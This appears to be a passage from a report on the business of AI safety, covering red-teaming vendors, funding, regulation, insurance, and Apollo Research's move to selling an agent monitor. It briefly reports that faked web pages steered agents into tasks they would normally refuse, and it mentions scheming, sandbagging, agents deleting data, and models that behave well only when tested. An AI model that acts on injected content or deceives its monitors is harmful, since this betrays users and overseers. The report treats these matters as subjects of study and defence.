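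*Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) describes how Alice's researchers try to make a model misbehave before its developer releases it. They write malicious prompts, look for jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its rules), and hide instructions in material the model will read (prompt injection). They also give it tasks to carry out as an agent. After release, businesses that use the model pay Alice to enforce their own policies and to run simulated attacks that look for data leaks.

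When it raised $140 million in August 2026, Alice (2026) said that its customers included eight of the top ten AI laboratories and that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, was nearly $100 million. Estimates of its valuation ranged from $700 million to about $1 billion, or seven to ten times that revenue. The revenue includes its older work for social platforms. TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026) reported that in January the company named TikTok and Amazon among its customers. Coverager's *Alice raises $140M for AI safety and security* reported that its AI business grew more than sixfold in two years, but the company did not disclose how much of its total revenue came from that business.

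Developers value this testing but do not have to spend much on it. Even if Anthropic were Alice's only customer, it would be spending about an eighth of 1% of its annualised revenue in October 2026. Developers also keep the results private. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, would not tell Bloomberg which models the company had tested, citing confidentiality. A business choosing between two models therefore cannot use Alice's findings to pick the safer one, and the developer of the safer model gets less commercial benefit from paying for the tests.

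### Dante Security

Dante Security sells protection against risky actions by the AI agents that companies use. An agent usually works with a real employee's credentials, so older security software treats its risky actions as those of an authorised person and allows them. Dina (2026), in *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*, explains that the product first finds every agent running in a company, including those nobody approved. It then records what people told each agent to do, what the agent did, and which data it touched. Every agent also gets a named human owner.

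Dante tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI and found it could steer them into tasks they would normally refuse, because they treated faked web pages as permission. Its own software then reconstructed what had happened and identified the person responsible. A vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence that the product works, but a customer can reproduce the flaw in the agents, which gives Dante a better answer to the lemons problem than a general warning about AI would.

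Dante is less than a year old and is only now getting its first paying customers. In November 2026 it raised $10 million from investors led by NFX, which has also backed Alice. Customers are paying for its product because they want to know which employee to call. The product may prove useful for more than preventing leaks, since a record of what agents were told and what they did would help investigators after a much worse incident.

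### Where investors have put their money

New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* gives totals by category. The last category in this table combines three of New Market Pitch's.

| Category | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | $103m | $124m | $153m |
| Interpretability and robustness | $0 | $100m | $150m |
| Standalone guardrails | $51m | $21m | $0 |
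| Monitoring, risk platforms and red-teaming | $215m | $381m | $136m |
| Total | $369m | $626m | $439m |

Goodfire and LMArena each raised $150 million of the 2026 total. Goodfire confirmed its amount in its own announcement. LMArena's rankings measure popularity more than safety. The 2026 total is a little over 0.1% of what American AI startups raised in the first half of the year.

The earlier figures are less certain than they look. New Market Pitch's own list of deals adds up to about $544 million for 2025, not $626 million, although it contains more deals, and it leaves out Goodfire. It also includes $100 million that a co-founder of Airia, which sells AI security and governance software, put into his own business. That investment isn't evidence that outside investors expect customers to appear. Both lists leave out Alice's $140 million, which came later.

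Forecasts of future sales deserve more suspicion, because they usually come from people with something to sell. Contrary Research, whose parent invests in startups, cites a market for "explainable AI" of about $10 billion in 2025, growing to $25 billion by 2030. Alice has been in business for eight years, counts most of the leading developers as customers, and has reached about $100 million, so the 2025 figure would require a hundred companies of its size. That is possible only with a very broad definition of the market. The *AI Assurance Technology Report* of 2024, another optimistic forecast, came from investors in the field, so it too is better read as a case for investing than as a measurement.

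### What happened after the takeovers

Several of the better-known AI security startups are no longer independent. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested models for weaknesses, in 2024 and used its technology in AI Defense. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and added its tools to Prisma AIRS, its own AI security platform. Check Point bought Lakera, whose filter blocks prompt injection, and F5 paid $180 million for CalypsoAI, whose products it now sells as F5 AI Guardrails and F5 AI Red Team. All four buyers already sold network or computer security to large companies.

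The products survived mostly as features of larger products. This fits the funding figures, which show funding for standalone guardrails falling from $51 million to nothing while monitoring and governance companies added guardrails to their own products. A security manager would rather add a feature to an existing contract than assess an unknown startup, and a large supplier's reputation partly solves the lemons problem. The takeovers probably made these tools available to many more customers than the startups could have reached. They also let companies whose customers want protection from hackers and leaks decide what to build next.

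These results look modest for investors. A venture fund that owned a fifth of CalypsoAI would have received $36 million from F5, while the fund in the earlier example needed $900 million to triple its investors' money. The same stake in Goodfire would bring in $1 billion at the reported price of $5 billion, and the interested buyer was a frontier developer.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes widely used software for testing AI applications. Promptfoo's investors included Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI planned to build the tests into its platform for business agents and keep the open-source version available. Developers who use the tests will probably catch more mistakes. But a company that used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's would now be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns.

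### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the money or performance a developer gives up to make a model safe. If safety always carried such a tax, competition would push developers to avoid safety work. The consultancy AE Studio argues that the tax can be negative, because some safety techniques make a model more useful. The standard example is training on human preferences, which alignment researchers developed to make models follow people's intentions. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. The technique helped make chatbots a mass product.

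Apart, an organisation that supports new safety researchers, applies the same reasoning to vendors in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. It expects businesses to pay for better alignment because they want fewer fabricated answers and more reliable products. Goodfire's work provides some support for this. The research institute Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a model to individual training examples and tested corrections that kept the model's other improvements.

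If a safety technique pays for itself, developers have good reason to produce it without help from anyone who cares about safety. Apart contrasts more than $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. A commenter pointed out that the larger figure must already include a great deal of work on reliability, security and monitoring, and the post's author agreed. Profitable gaps in a market can stay open for years, so a vendor may still make a difference by supplying the technique earlier, but its contribution is then only the time it saves.

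Reliability also speeds up deployment. Suppose a product halves the rate of errors that customers notice, and customers respond by using AI 50% more. The total number of errors they notice falls by 25%. But if the product does nothing about failures that customers can't see, or that harm only other people, those failures rise by 50%. The product helps its buyers but may leave everyone else worse off, depending on how much it speeds up adoption and how many hidden failures the same technique prevents.

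Goodfire's essay on intentional design describes a way to stop models from learning harmful lessons that nobody intended to teach them, which would matter a great deal for more powerful systems. The essay also predicts "a dramatically better return to scale", meaning more capability from the same computing power. A developer in a race is more likely to use that gain to train a stronger model than to train an equally capable one more cheaply and spend the savings on testing.

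Some people who want AI to slow down object to fixing its mistakes because they think the mistakes help slow it down. That objection is hard to defend for errors that injure people now. It also assumes that developers would hold back if their models stayed unreliable, but so far they have released and sold unreliable models. The objection is stronger against products that remove only the errors customers complain about, because companies often keep a person in charge on account of those errors.

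## How law, liability and insurance create demand for AI safety

Companies buy safety products mainly to avoid their own losses, but governments and insurers can make them pay for other people's losses too. In the earlier example, a firm with a 2% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm would pay only $500,000 a year to halve that chance, too little for a product that costs $2 million to supply. A fine of more than $1.5 million a year for going without the product would give the firm reason to buy it. So would holding the firm liable for all the harm, provided it had $10 billion to lose. An insurer covering that harm could charge the firm less if it used the product, and a government could refuse to buy from the firm if it didn't.

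### Duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act requires precautions directly. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or control the safety of a regulated product. The seller must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, or face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Before selling the system, the seller must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. For hiring, credit and most other listed uses, the seller does this check itself. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The high-risk rules therefore create more demand for record-keeping and monitoring software than for independent tests.

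Most of that demand has not yet arrived. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Partly for this reason, the EU postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". A vendor that hired staff to serve customers from August 2026 has to pay them for another 16 months, and it can't sell tests against unfinished standards.

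The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce any large-scale risks they find. The Act lets developers do this testing themselves, but those who sign a voluntary code of practice agree to use independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. This code is probably Europe's main source of demand for outside testing for catastrophic risks, but only a few companies train models this capable.

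California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. It applies chiefly to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments for new models and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside testers, but the law doesn't require using any. An earlier version of SB 53 required a yearly audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

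SB 53 gives developers a reason to test before they publish claims about catastrophic risk, because it forbids misleading ones. But a developer can loosen its safety framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law would have let Anthropic drop its promise to stop training. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which Anthropic was taking in every seven minutes in October 2026, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

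### Audits and licensed verifiers

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report with sensitive parts removed. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law but doesn't have to test any model, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak safety framework could pass.

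Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of auditors, because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. The market will also be small. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, auditors would earn $50 million in total, about half of what Alice already earns.

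Another proposal is for the state to license private verification bodies, which AI companies would hire. The state would supervise a few verifiers instead of every model, and the verifiers could update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. In September 2026, California adopted a version that lets developers choose whether to use a verifier. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set rules for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

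The incentive to hire a verifier is weaker than SB 813's early supporters wanted. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. An audit may still be worth paying for. If it cut a developer's chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit by five percentage points, it would save the developer an expected $10 million once someone sued.

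| Law | Outside assessment | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required for a minority | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Only under a voluntary code, with exceptions | In force |
| California SB 53 | Not required | In force |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yearly audit of compliance | Audits start in January 2028 |
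| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary | Criteria due by January 2028, register by January 2029 |

Other governments may follow, or Congress may override state laws. Virginia is studying a licensing scheme, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives released a draft bill that would license verifiers nationally and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If such a bill passed without the audit requirement, the Illinois audit market might never open.

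Companies that would sell the audits have supported these laws. Eticas, which audits algorithms, registered its support for SB 813, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill. OpenAI also supported SB 813 and AB 1405, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government require independent evaluation, explore licensing evaluators and help fund them. Trade associations for the wider software industry mostly opposed California's laws, warning of conflicting state rules and arguing that AI auditing barely existed as a profession.

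Auditors stand to gain from compulsory audits, so their support is weak evidence that audits work. Large developers might also gain if the cost of audits held back smaller competitors, but this is a poor explanation for their support in Illinois, where companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audit. There is less evidence of how investors in safety vendors lobby, though Andreessen Horowitz has campaigned for light regulation despite its stakes in testing companies.

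### Liability and bankruptcy

A company that is liable for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way of preventing it, without a regulator choosing the precaution. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and in 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that this weakens its incentive to be careful. He called this the "judgment-proof" problem, because a court's judgment can't take anything more from someone who has no assets left.

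Suppose the firm in the earlier example is liable for the full $10 billion but owns only $150 million. A 2% chance of bankruptcy costs its owners $3 million a year on average. The product that halves the risk is worth $1.5 million a year to them, so they still won't pay $2 million for it, even though it would prevent $100 million a year in expected harm.

The same firm will buy too little insurance. Full cover would cost at least $200 million a year (2% of $10 billion), and nearly all of that would protect strangers. The owners need at most $150 million of cover to protect what they have, which would cost about $3 million a year. The other $9.85 billion of harm stays uninsured.

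The government could require the firm to carry more insurance. For $1 billion of cover, the premium would be about $20 million a year, or $10 million with the safety product, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. Paying $2 million for the product would then cut the firm's premium by $10 million. Shavell pointed out that this depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. An insurer that couldn't tell whether the firm used the product would charge the same premium either way, and the insured firm would have even less reason to buy it.

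By contrast, the largest frontier developers could pay for some disasters. Anthropic reported holding $131 billion in 2026, enough to cover a $10 billion disaster but not a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, more than ten times Anthropic's value at its listing. Liability also could not be enforced if AI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

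The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting some of the money earlier. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. The company would pay while it was still solvent, and its competitors would have reason to expect the same treatment. However, the proposal only works if a small accident comes first, and a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen.

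American law does not yet clearly define how careful an AI developer must be. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty would probably increase demand for testing, because a developer accused of carelessness would need to show what it had checked. The draft bill would also override state AI laws.

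### How an insurer decides what to charge

An insurer can give companies a financial reason to be safe even when no law requires it, as insurers of steam boilers did in the nineteenth century. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which Geoff Ralston's fund has invested in, is trying to do this for AI agents. It had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), and one of its founders was Anthropic's first product hire.

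AIUC starts from a standard called AIUC-1, which lists the protections an agent should have in areas such as security, reliability and privacy. An auditor checks whether a company has those protections, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, breaks its rules or makes things up. The testers repeat their attacks at least every three months because the agent and the model beneath it keep changing.

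The results help the insurer set a premium. If an agent without protections has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $2 million claim, the average cost to the insurer is $40,000 a year. If the audit suggests that the protections halve that chance, the average cost falls to $20,000, and the insurer can offer a discount of up to $20,000. That is the most the discount can contribute towards the cost of the protections. Finally, the insurer lists exclusions, the losses it won't pay for. The customer gets no discount for preventing those losses. For example, an insurer that excludes the misuse of a model to build weapons has no reason to reward a developer for preventing it.

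Many companies began using agents before they could buy insurance for them, so Neely's prediction that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one" is too strong. He argues more convincingly that insurance makes a certificate more credible, because an insurer that relied on a worthless certificate has to pay claims, while an auditor may still keep its fee. AIUC has this incentive to certify carefully only to the extent that it bears the claims itself instead of passing them to other insurers.

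### What insurers cover and exclude

Until recently, most business insurance neither mentioned nor excluded AI. A company whose chatbot defamed someone could claim under its ordinary liability policy and argue that the wording covered it. Cyber policies usually cover hacking, but an AI agent that deletes a customer's database using a valid password may not meet that description. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, August 2026) reported that insurers were changing their cyber policies in response to agents.

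Other insurers have been removing coverage for AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion covering almost any use of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build up an AI insurance market in the United States.

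The exclusions create a market for separate policies. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced one for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as covering situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out, at a time when ISO's exclusions are spreading. Munich Re, a reinsurer, which is a company that insures other insurers, has offered cover since 2018 for AI that performs worse than its seller promised. Armilla sells a similar policy through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused by failing chatbots and other AI tools.

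These policies protect businesses from fairly ordinary failures. They also make AI easier to adopt, which is why Allen wants more of them. But wider use could increase any harm they don't cover.

### Why insurers avoid catastrophes

Insurance works best when many customers face similar risks and their losses happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million claim. It can expect ten claims a year, costing $20 million. If the claims are independent, it will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so $40 million would cover its claims in nearly any year.

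Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a flaw that has a 1% yearly chance of affecting all of them at once. The average cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer now pays nothing in most years and $2 billion in a year when the flaw affects them, so it has to keep $2 billion available. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cover costs another $100 million a year. Each customer's yearly premium rises from about $20,000 to $120,000, and few businesses would pay that to insure against an average loss of $20,000.

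Real AI risks lie between these two cases. Thousands of companies rely on models from a handful of developers, so their losses may be closely linked. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single AI mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

AI disasters are also hard to price because they are rare. Insurers price car accidents from millions of past claims, but they have no record of AI disasters, so they can't tell whether the yearly chance of one is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The premium would be 100 times higher in the first case. Insurers who are that unsure usually set a low limit on what they will pay or exclude the risk. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 3% of the $10 billion failure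 in the example.

Governments could cover losses above what private insurers can bear, and charge developers for it. This would compensate victims, but if every developer paid the same price, the charge would give them no reason to be safer. To charge safer developers less, governments would need the evidence about risk that insurers lack.

### Government purchasing and the UK market

A government can also create demand as a customer. If a health service buys only independently tested diagnostic software, developers have to pay for testing to win the contract, and patients benefit without having to negotiate. In 2024 the UK government published a draft of AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire about how a company manages its AI systems, and said it hoped to make the questionnaire part of public purchasing. Companies would fill it in themselves, so it would create little demand for outside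 testing.

Official figures suggest the UK already has a substantial market for AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and certification. In November 2024 the government estimated that 524 companies supplied it, employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion a year to the economy. It expected the contribution to reach £6.5 billion by 2035. But only 84 of the companies specialised in AI assurance. The others included consultancies and AI developers that offered it alongside other services, so the total is a poor guide to how much anyone spends on preventing catastrophes.

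The government's roadmap for third-party assurance, published in September 2025, found that buyers struggled to judge the quality of what they were buying, as Akerlof's model would predict. The government considered certifying individual assessors and accrediting whole companies, but decided that the field was too young for an immediate scheme. Instead it planned to have a group of experts draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, which could later lead to professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. These measures should improve the supply of assurance, but they don't require anyone to buy it.

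### The cheapest certificate

A company that buys a test because the law requires one may care only about passing. Suppose one auditor charges $2 million and spends months looking for problems, while another charges $200,000 and checks the paperwork. If the regulator accepts both certificates, most companies will choose the second auditor, and the first must then do less work or leave the market. Good investigations are expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one METR inquiry into a hacking incident used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for.

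The usual reply is that a government can start with an easy requirement and tighten it later, once enough auditors exist. US state laws offer some support for this. California passed SB 53 in 2025 without requiring audits, and a year later Illinois adopted much of its text and added an audit requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move from self-reporting to verification. Illinois also requires auditors to publish their methods and sign their reports, which makes careless work easier to spot.

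Requirements can also be delayed, as the EU's were when its standards were late, and they depend on somebody knowing what to test for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. If certificates covering data leaks are too easy to get, a regulator can demand a harder test, because such tests exist. But researchers have yet to invent a reliable test for a model that behaves well only while people are testing it.

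## What selling does to a safety research agenda

Researchers have yet to invent many of the tests that a strict safety law would need, and they need funding to develop them. Apollo Research, a London organisation founded in 2023, studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its makers did not intend. It relied on grants at first. After 18 months, it was still looking for donors who would commit a million dollars or more a year, and fundraising took up much of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation and started building a product.

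Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, defended the change in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*. It is more useful than most arguments for selling safety because it also describes when selling would do harm.

### What has to be true

Hobbhahn defines AGI as AI that can carry out safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. He wants companies to sell products that make such systems safer, but only if improving the product for customers also improves safety at the frontier. Otherwise, he thinks selling is an "actively bad idea" because it pulls the company towards less useful work.

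The condition depends on transfer, meaning how much of what a company learns from today's customers helps make much more capable systems safer. Hobbhahn expects the first AI systems that can automate AI research to be larger versions of current ones, so a tool that checks an agent's commands today should still be useful then. He also expects some solutions to one problem to help with another. Better access controls, for example, protect against both leaks, which worry many customers, and scheming, which worries few. He calls the assumption about future systems "very load-bearing", and accepts that anyone who thinks progress on safety depends on a theoretical breakthrough should reject his case.

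Whether a company does more good than a nonprofit depends partly on how much its product work helps frontier safety. As an invented example, suppose a nonprofit can afford 20 researchers, while a company could employ 60 people, with 50 working on the product and 10 on research that no customer pays for. If an hour of product work does a fraction t as much for frontier safety as an hour of research, the company does more good when 10 + 50t > 20, or when t exceeds 20%. If commercial pressure later moves eight of the ten researchers to the product, t must exceed 31%. If the product also helps capabilities, t would have to be higher still.

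Hobbhahn thinks the condition is plausible for tests of AI models, monitoring of agents, interpretability, red-teaming and computer security. He thinks it fails for almost all theory, and that groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the mathematical foundations of alignment, should not become companies. He would also keep most governance research in nonprofits, or in small teams that a larger organisation shields from the need to make a profit. Other good research could support a small consultancy, but not a business that would grow enough to interest investors.

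Hobbhahn's other reason for selling is scale. He predicted that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that venture capital would supply the money faster than donors. The safety nonprofit Luthien also gave speed as a reason for becoming a company, complaining that grant cycles were slower than the market it wanted to influence, but it had also joined Seldon's accelerator, which required a for-profit structure. Hobbhahn would prefer funders to pay for a six-month trial and decide afterwards whether their money counts as an investment or a donation. Founders could then test whether their research makes a good product before choosing a legal form.

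Some founders have moved away from for-profit plans. Coordinal Research, which wants to automate safety research, began with plans for a startup, but its founder wrote in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* that it had spent two months moving towards nonprofit status. He was still unsure, and had found that people in the field gave opposite opinions of the same business idea and that one person might reverse their opinion within a month.

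### From safety tests to training environments

AI developers that buy safety tests will also want capability tests and training environments, which Hobbhahn expects to be more profitable for the seller. Moving from safety tests to training environments takes little technical work, because a safety test can have the same three parts as an environment for a coding agent: a task, some software to work on and a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. The test becomes a training environment when the developer uses the grades to reward the model.

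Demand for environments has grown quickly. The Information reported that Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells them, went from $1 million in annualised revenue to more than $60 million within months. Alice, which tests models for most of the leading developers, took eight years to approach $100 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz led a $43 million round in March 2026 for Deeptune, which builds what it calls "training gyms" for agents that do office work. A safety vendor short of cash could probably enter this market with its existing staff.

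Mechanize shows how valuable those skills are. Its founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and depends largely on donors who worry about AI. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that they would build work environments, tests and training data to allow "the full automation of the economy". They put the potential market at $60 trillion a year, the total that the world's workers earn. Their backers included Daniel Gross, who had co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mechanize sells its environments to companies that train models, and does not train any itself.

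Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was in talks in August 2026 to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion, or about $43 million for each of the company's roughly 35 people. The recruits were to help evaluate and develop Google's models. In September, Sina reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购* (2026), citing Business Insider, that Google had completed the deal.

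Mechanize is a poor example of customers corrupting a safety company, although some people in AI safety saw it as a betrayal. Its founders had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk before they left Epoch, a nonprofit that had never sold safety products. Donors' money had not kept Epoch away from capability work either. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 advanced mathematics problems from Epoch and owned them. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* still offers to design tests of AI capabilities for paying clients. Epoch's donors do not seem to mind, since Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder.

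Mechanize does illustrate a temptation that a commenter described in the discussion Coordinal's founder started. Unlike most investors, people who worry about AI expect it to become extremely powerful. If they try to profit from what they know and others don't, the obvious bets are on building powerful AI or speeding up AI research.

### Apollo since it began selling

Apollo Research has not taken this route so far. Its *A Science of Scheming* lists eight releases from four developers that Apollo examined between February and October 2026, compared with seven from two developers in all of 2025. Apollo still looks for deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It declined to give a formal assessment of one of the eight releases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

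Apollo Research's priorities have also moved away from what developers most readily buy. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) moved evaluations down to second place, behind basic research on how scheming arises in training, arguing that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". This complicates the argument of Hobbhahn's essay, which four months earlier had put evaluations among the fields best suited to companies. Software for running tests may work on future models, but the results go out of date. Apollo had found a similar problem in July 2025, when its tests for the precursors of scheming did little to predict how models behaved in its tests for scheming.

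Customers may not be paying for this basic research. When Apollo Research converted, it said that philanthropy would keep funding some of its research and its governance work (Apollo Research, 2026). The governance work has since grown to include plans for a Washington office. Apollo set up a separate group for the product. Apollo is therefore evidence that a company can sell a product without giving up other research, at least while donors share the cost, but it is much weaker evidence that sales can replace donors.

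The product, Watcher, appeared four weeks after the conversion, in Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). It checks what a coding agent is about to do and blocks risky actions that nobody asked for, such as a change to a company's live systems. Hobbhahn had warned that a company selling monitors might profit more from using them to analyse capabilities. Watcher's marketing has moved some way in that direction. Apollo Research's *Watcher* tells customers that good security tools should "actively speed engineers up", and offers to catch agents that ignore instructions or write poor code. It aims for agents that engineers "trust enough to leave running". This is a sensible way to sell a monitor, but it also encourages companies to give agents more work with less supervision.

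Hobbhahn's essay describes another kind of drift, in which AI developers are too small a market and the company starts serving ordinary businesses, with no clear argument that the work transfers. Apollo planned from the start to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, and then more widely. By December 2026 anyone could install Watcher with one command, according to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. Apollo does have an argument that its work transfers. It has studied tens of thousands of real sessions with coding agents and found more than 40 recurring kinds of failure, and it would have had trouble collecting as much from a laboratory. It also says it uses what it learns from deployments to improve its monitors and publishes findings for AI developers to use.

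Ordinary failures may not resemble the dangerous ones. An agent that deletes the wrong folder usually does not try to hide it, while a scheming agent would. Apollo tests proposed changes to its monitors on past sessions it has already flagged, so the monitors improve most at catching failures that somebody has noticed. Its attacks on its own safeguards are more relevant because they show whether an agent could get past a monitor if it tried. Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is the most promising field for a safety product, but he concedes that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

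Apollo chose its first investors, including Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund, because they supported its mission. A larger round might bring in investors who care only about sales. To prepare for that, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also go to a mission director. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. The other two directors can outvote him.

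### Changes of course with other causes

Conjecture, a London startup founded in 2022, is often cited as a cautionary tale. Its founders wanted investors, and eventually customers, to pay for alignment research. Its backers included Gross, Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, who all later invested in Mechanize. Conjecture published early work on sparse autoencoders, the technique Goodfire later used in its first product. Within about a year, it had moved from interpretability to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow, and had released a transcription tool.

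The founders presented the new research as their best idea for making AI controllable, and no customer seems to have asked for it. The transcription tool looks more like drift away from safety, since turning speech into text has no obvious safety benefit. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the autoencoders, later co-founded Apollo and then moved to Goodfire. Apollo's publication list contains no interpretability paper after February 2025, eleven months before it became a company. Research groups abandon projects for many reasons, so a change of course after an investment does not show that the investment caused it.

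On 3 December 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team would concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. The team had previously sought a complete explanation of how neural networks work. Lindsey gave scientific reasons for the change, although an outsider could easily have attributed it to impatient shareholders. A complete explanation had proved very difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going well. Monitors based on such tools already run in Anthropic's products, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

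Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* earlier reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work too. Whatever the reasons, two of the organisations best able to pursue a full explanation are now putting less into it. If the 18-month projects fail against more capable models, people will wish more researchers had kept working towards the older goal, but customers and investors have little reason to pay for that work in the meantime.

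### What AI companies publish

Published papers give a rough picture of how companies choose safety research topics. In 2024 Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. Most were about interpretability or better training on human feedback, which also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. The companies had published little or nothing on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, or on designing systems to be safe from the start.

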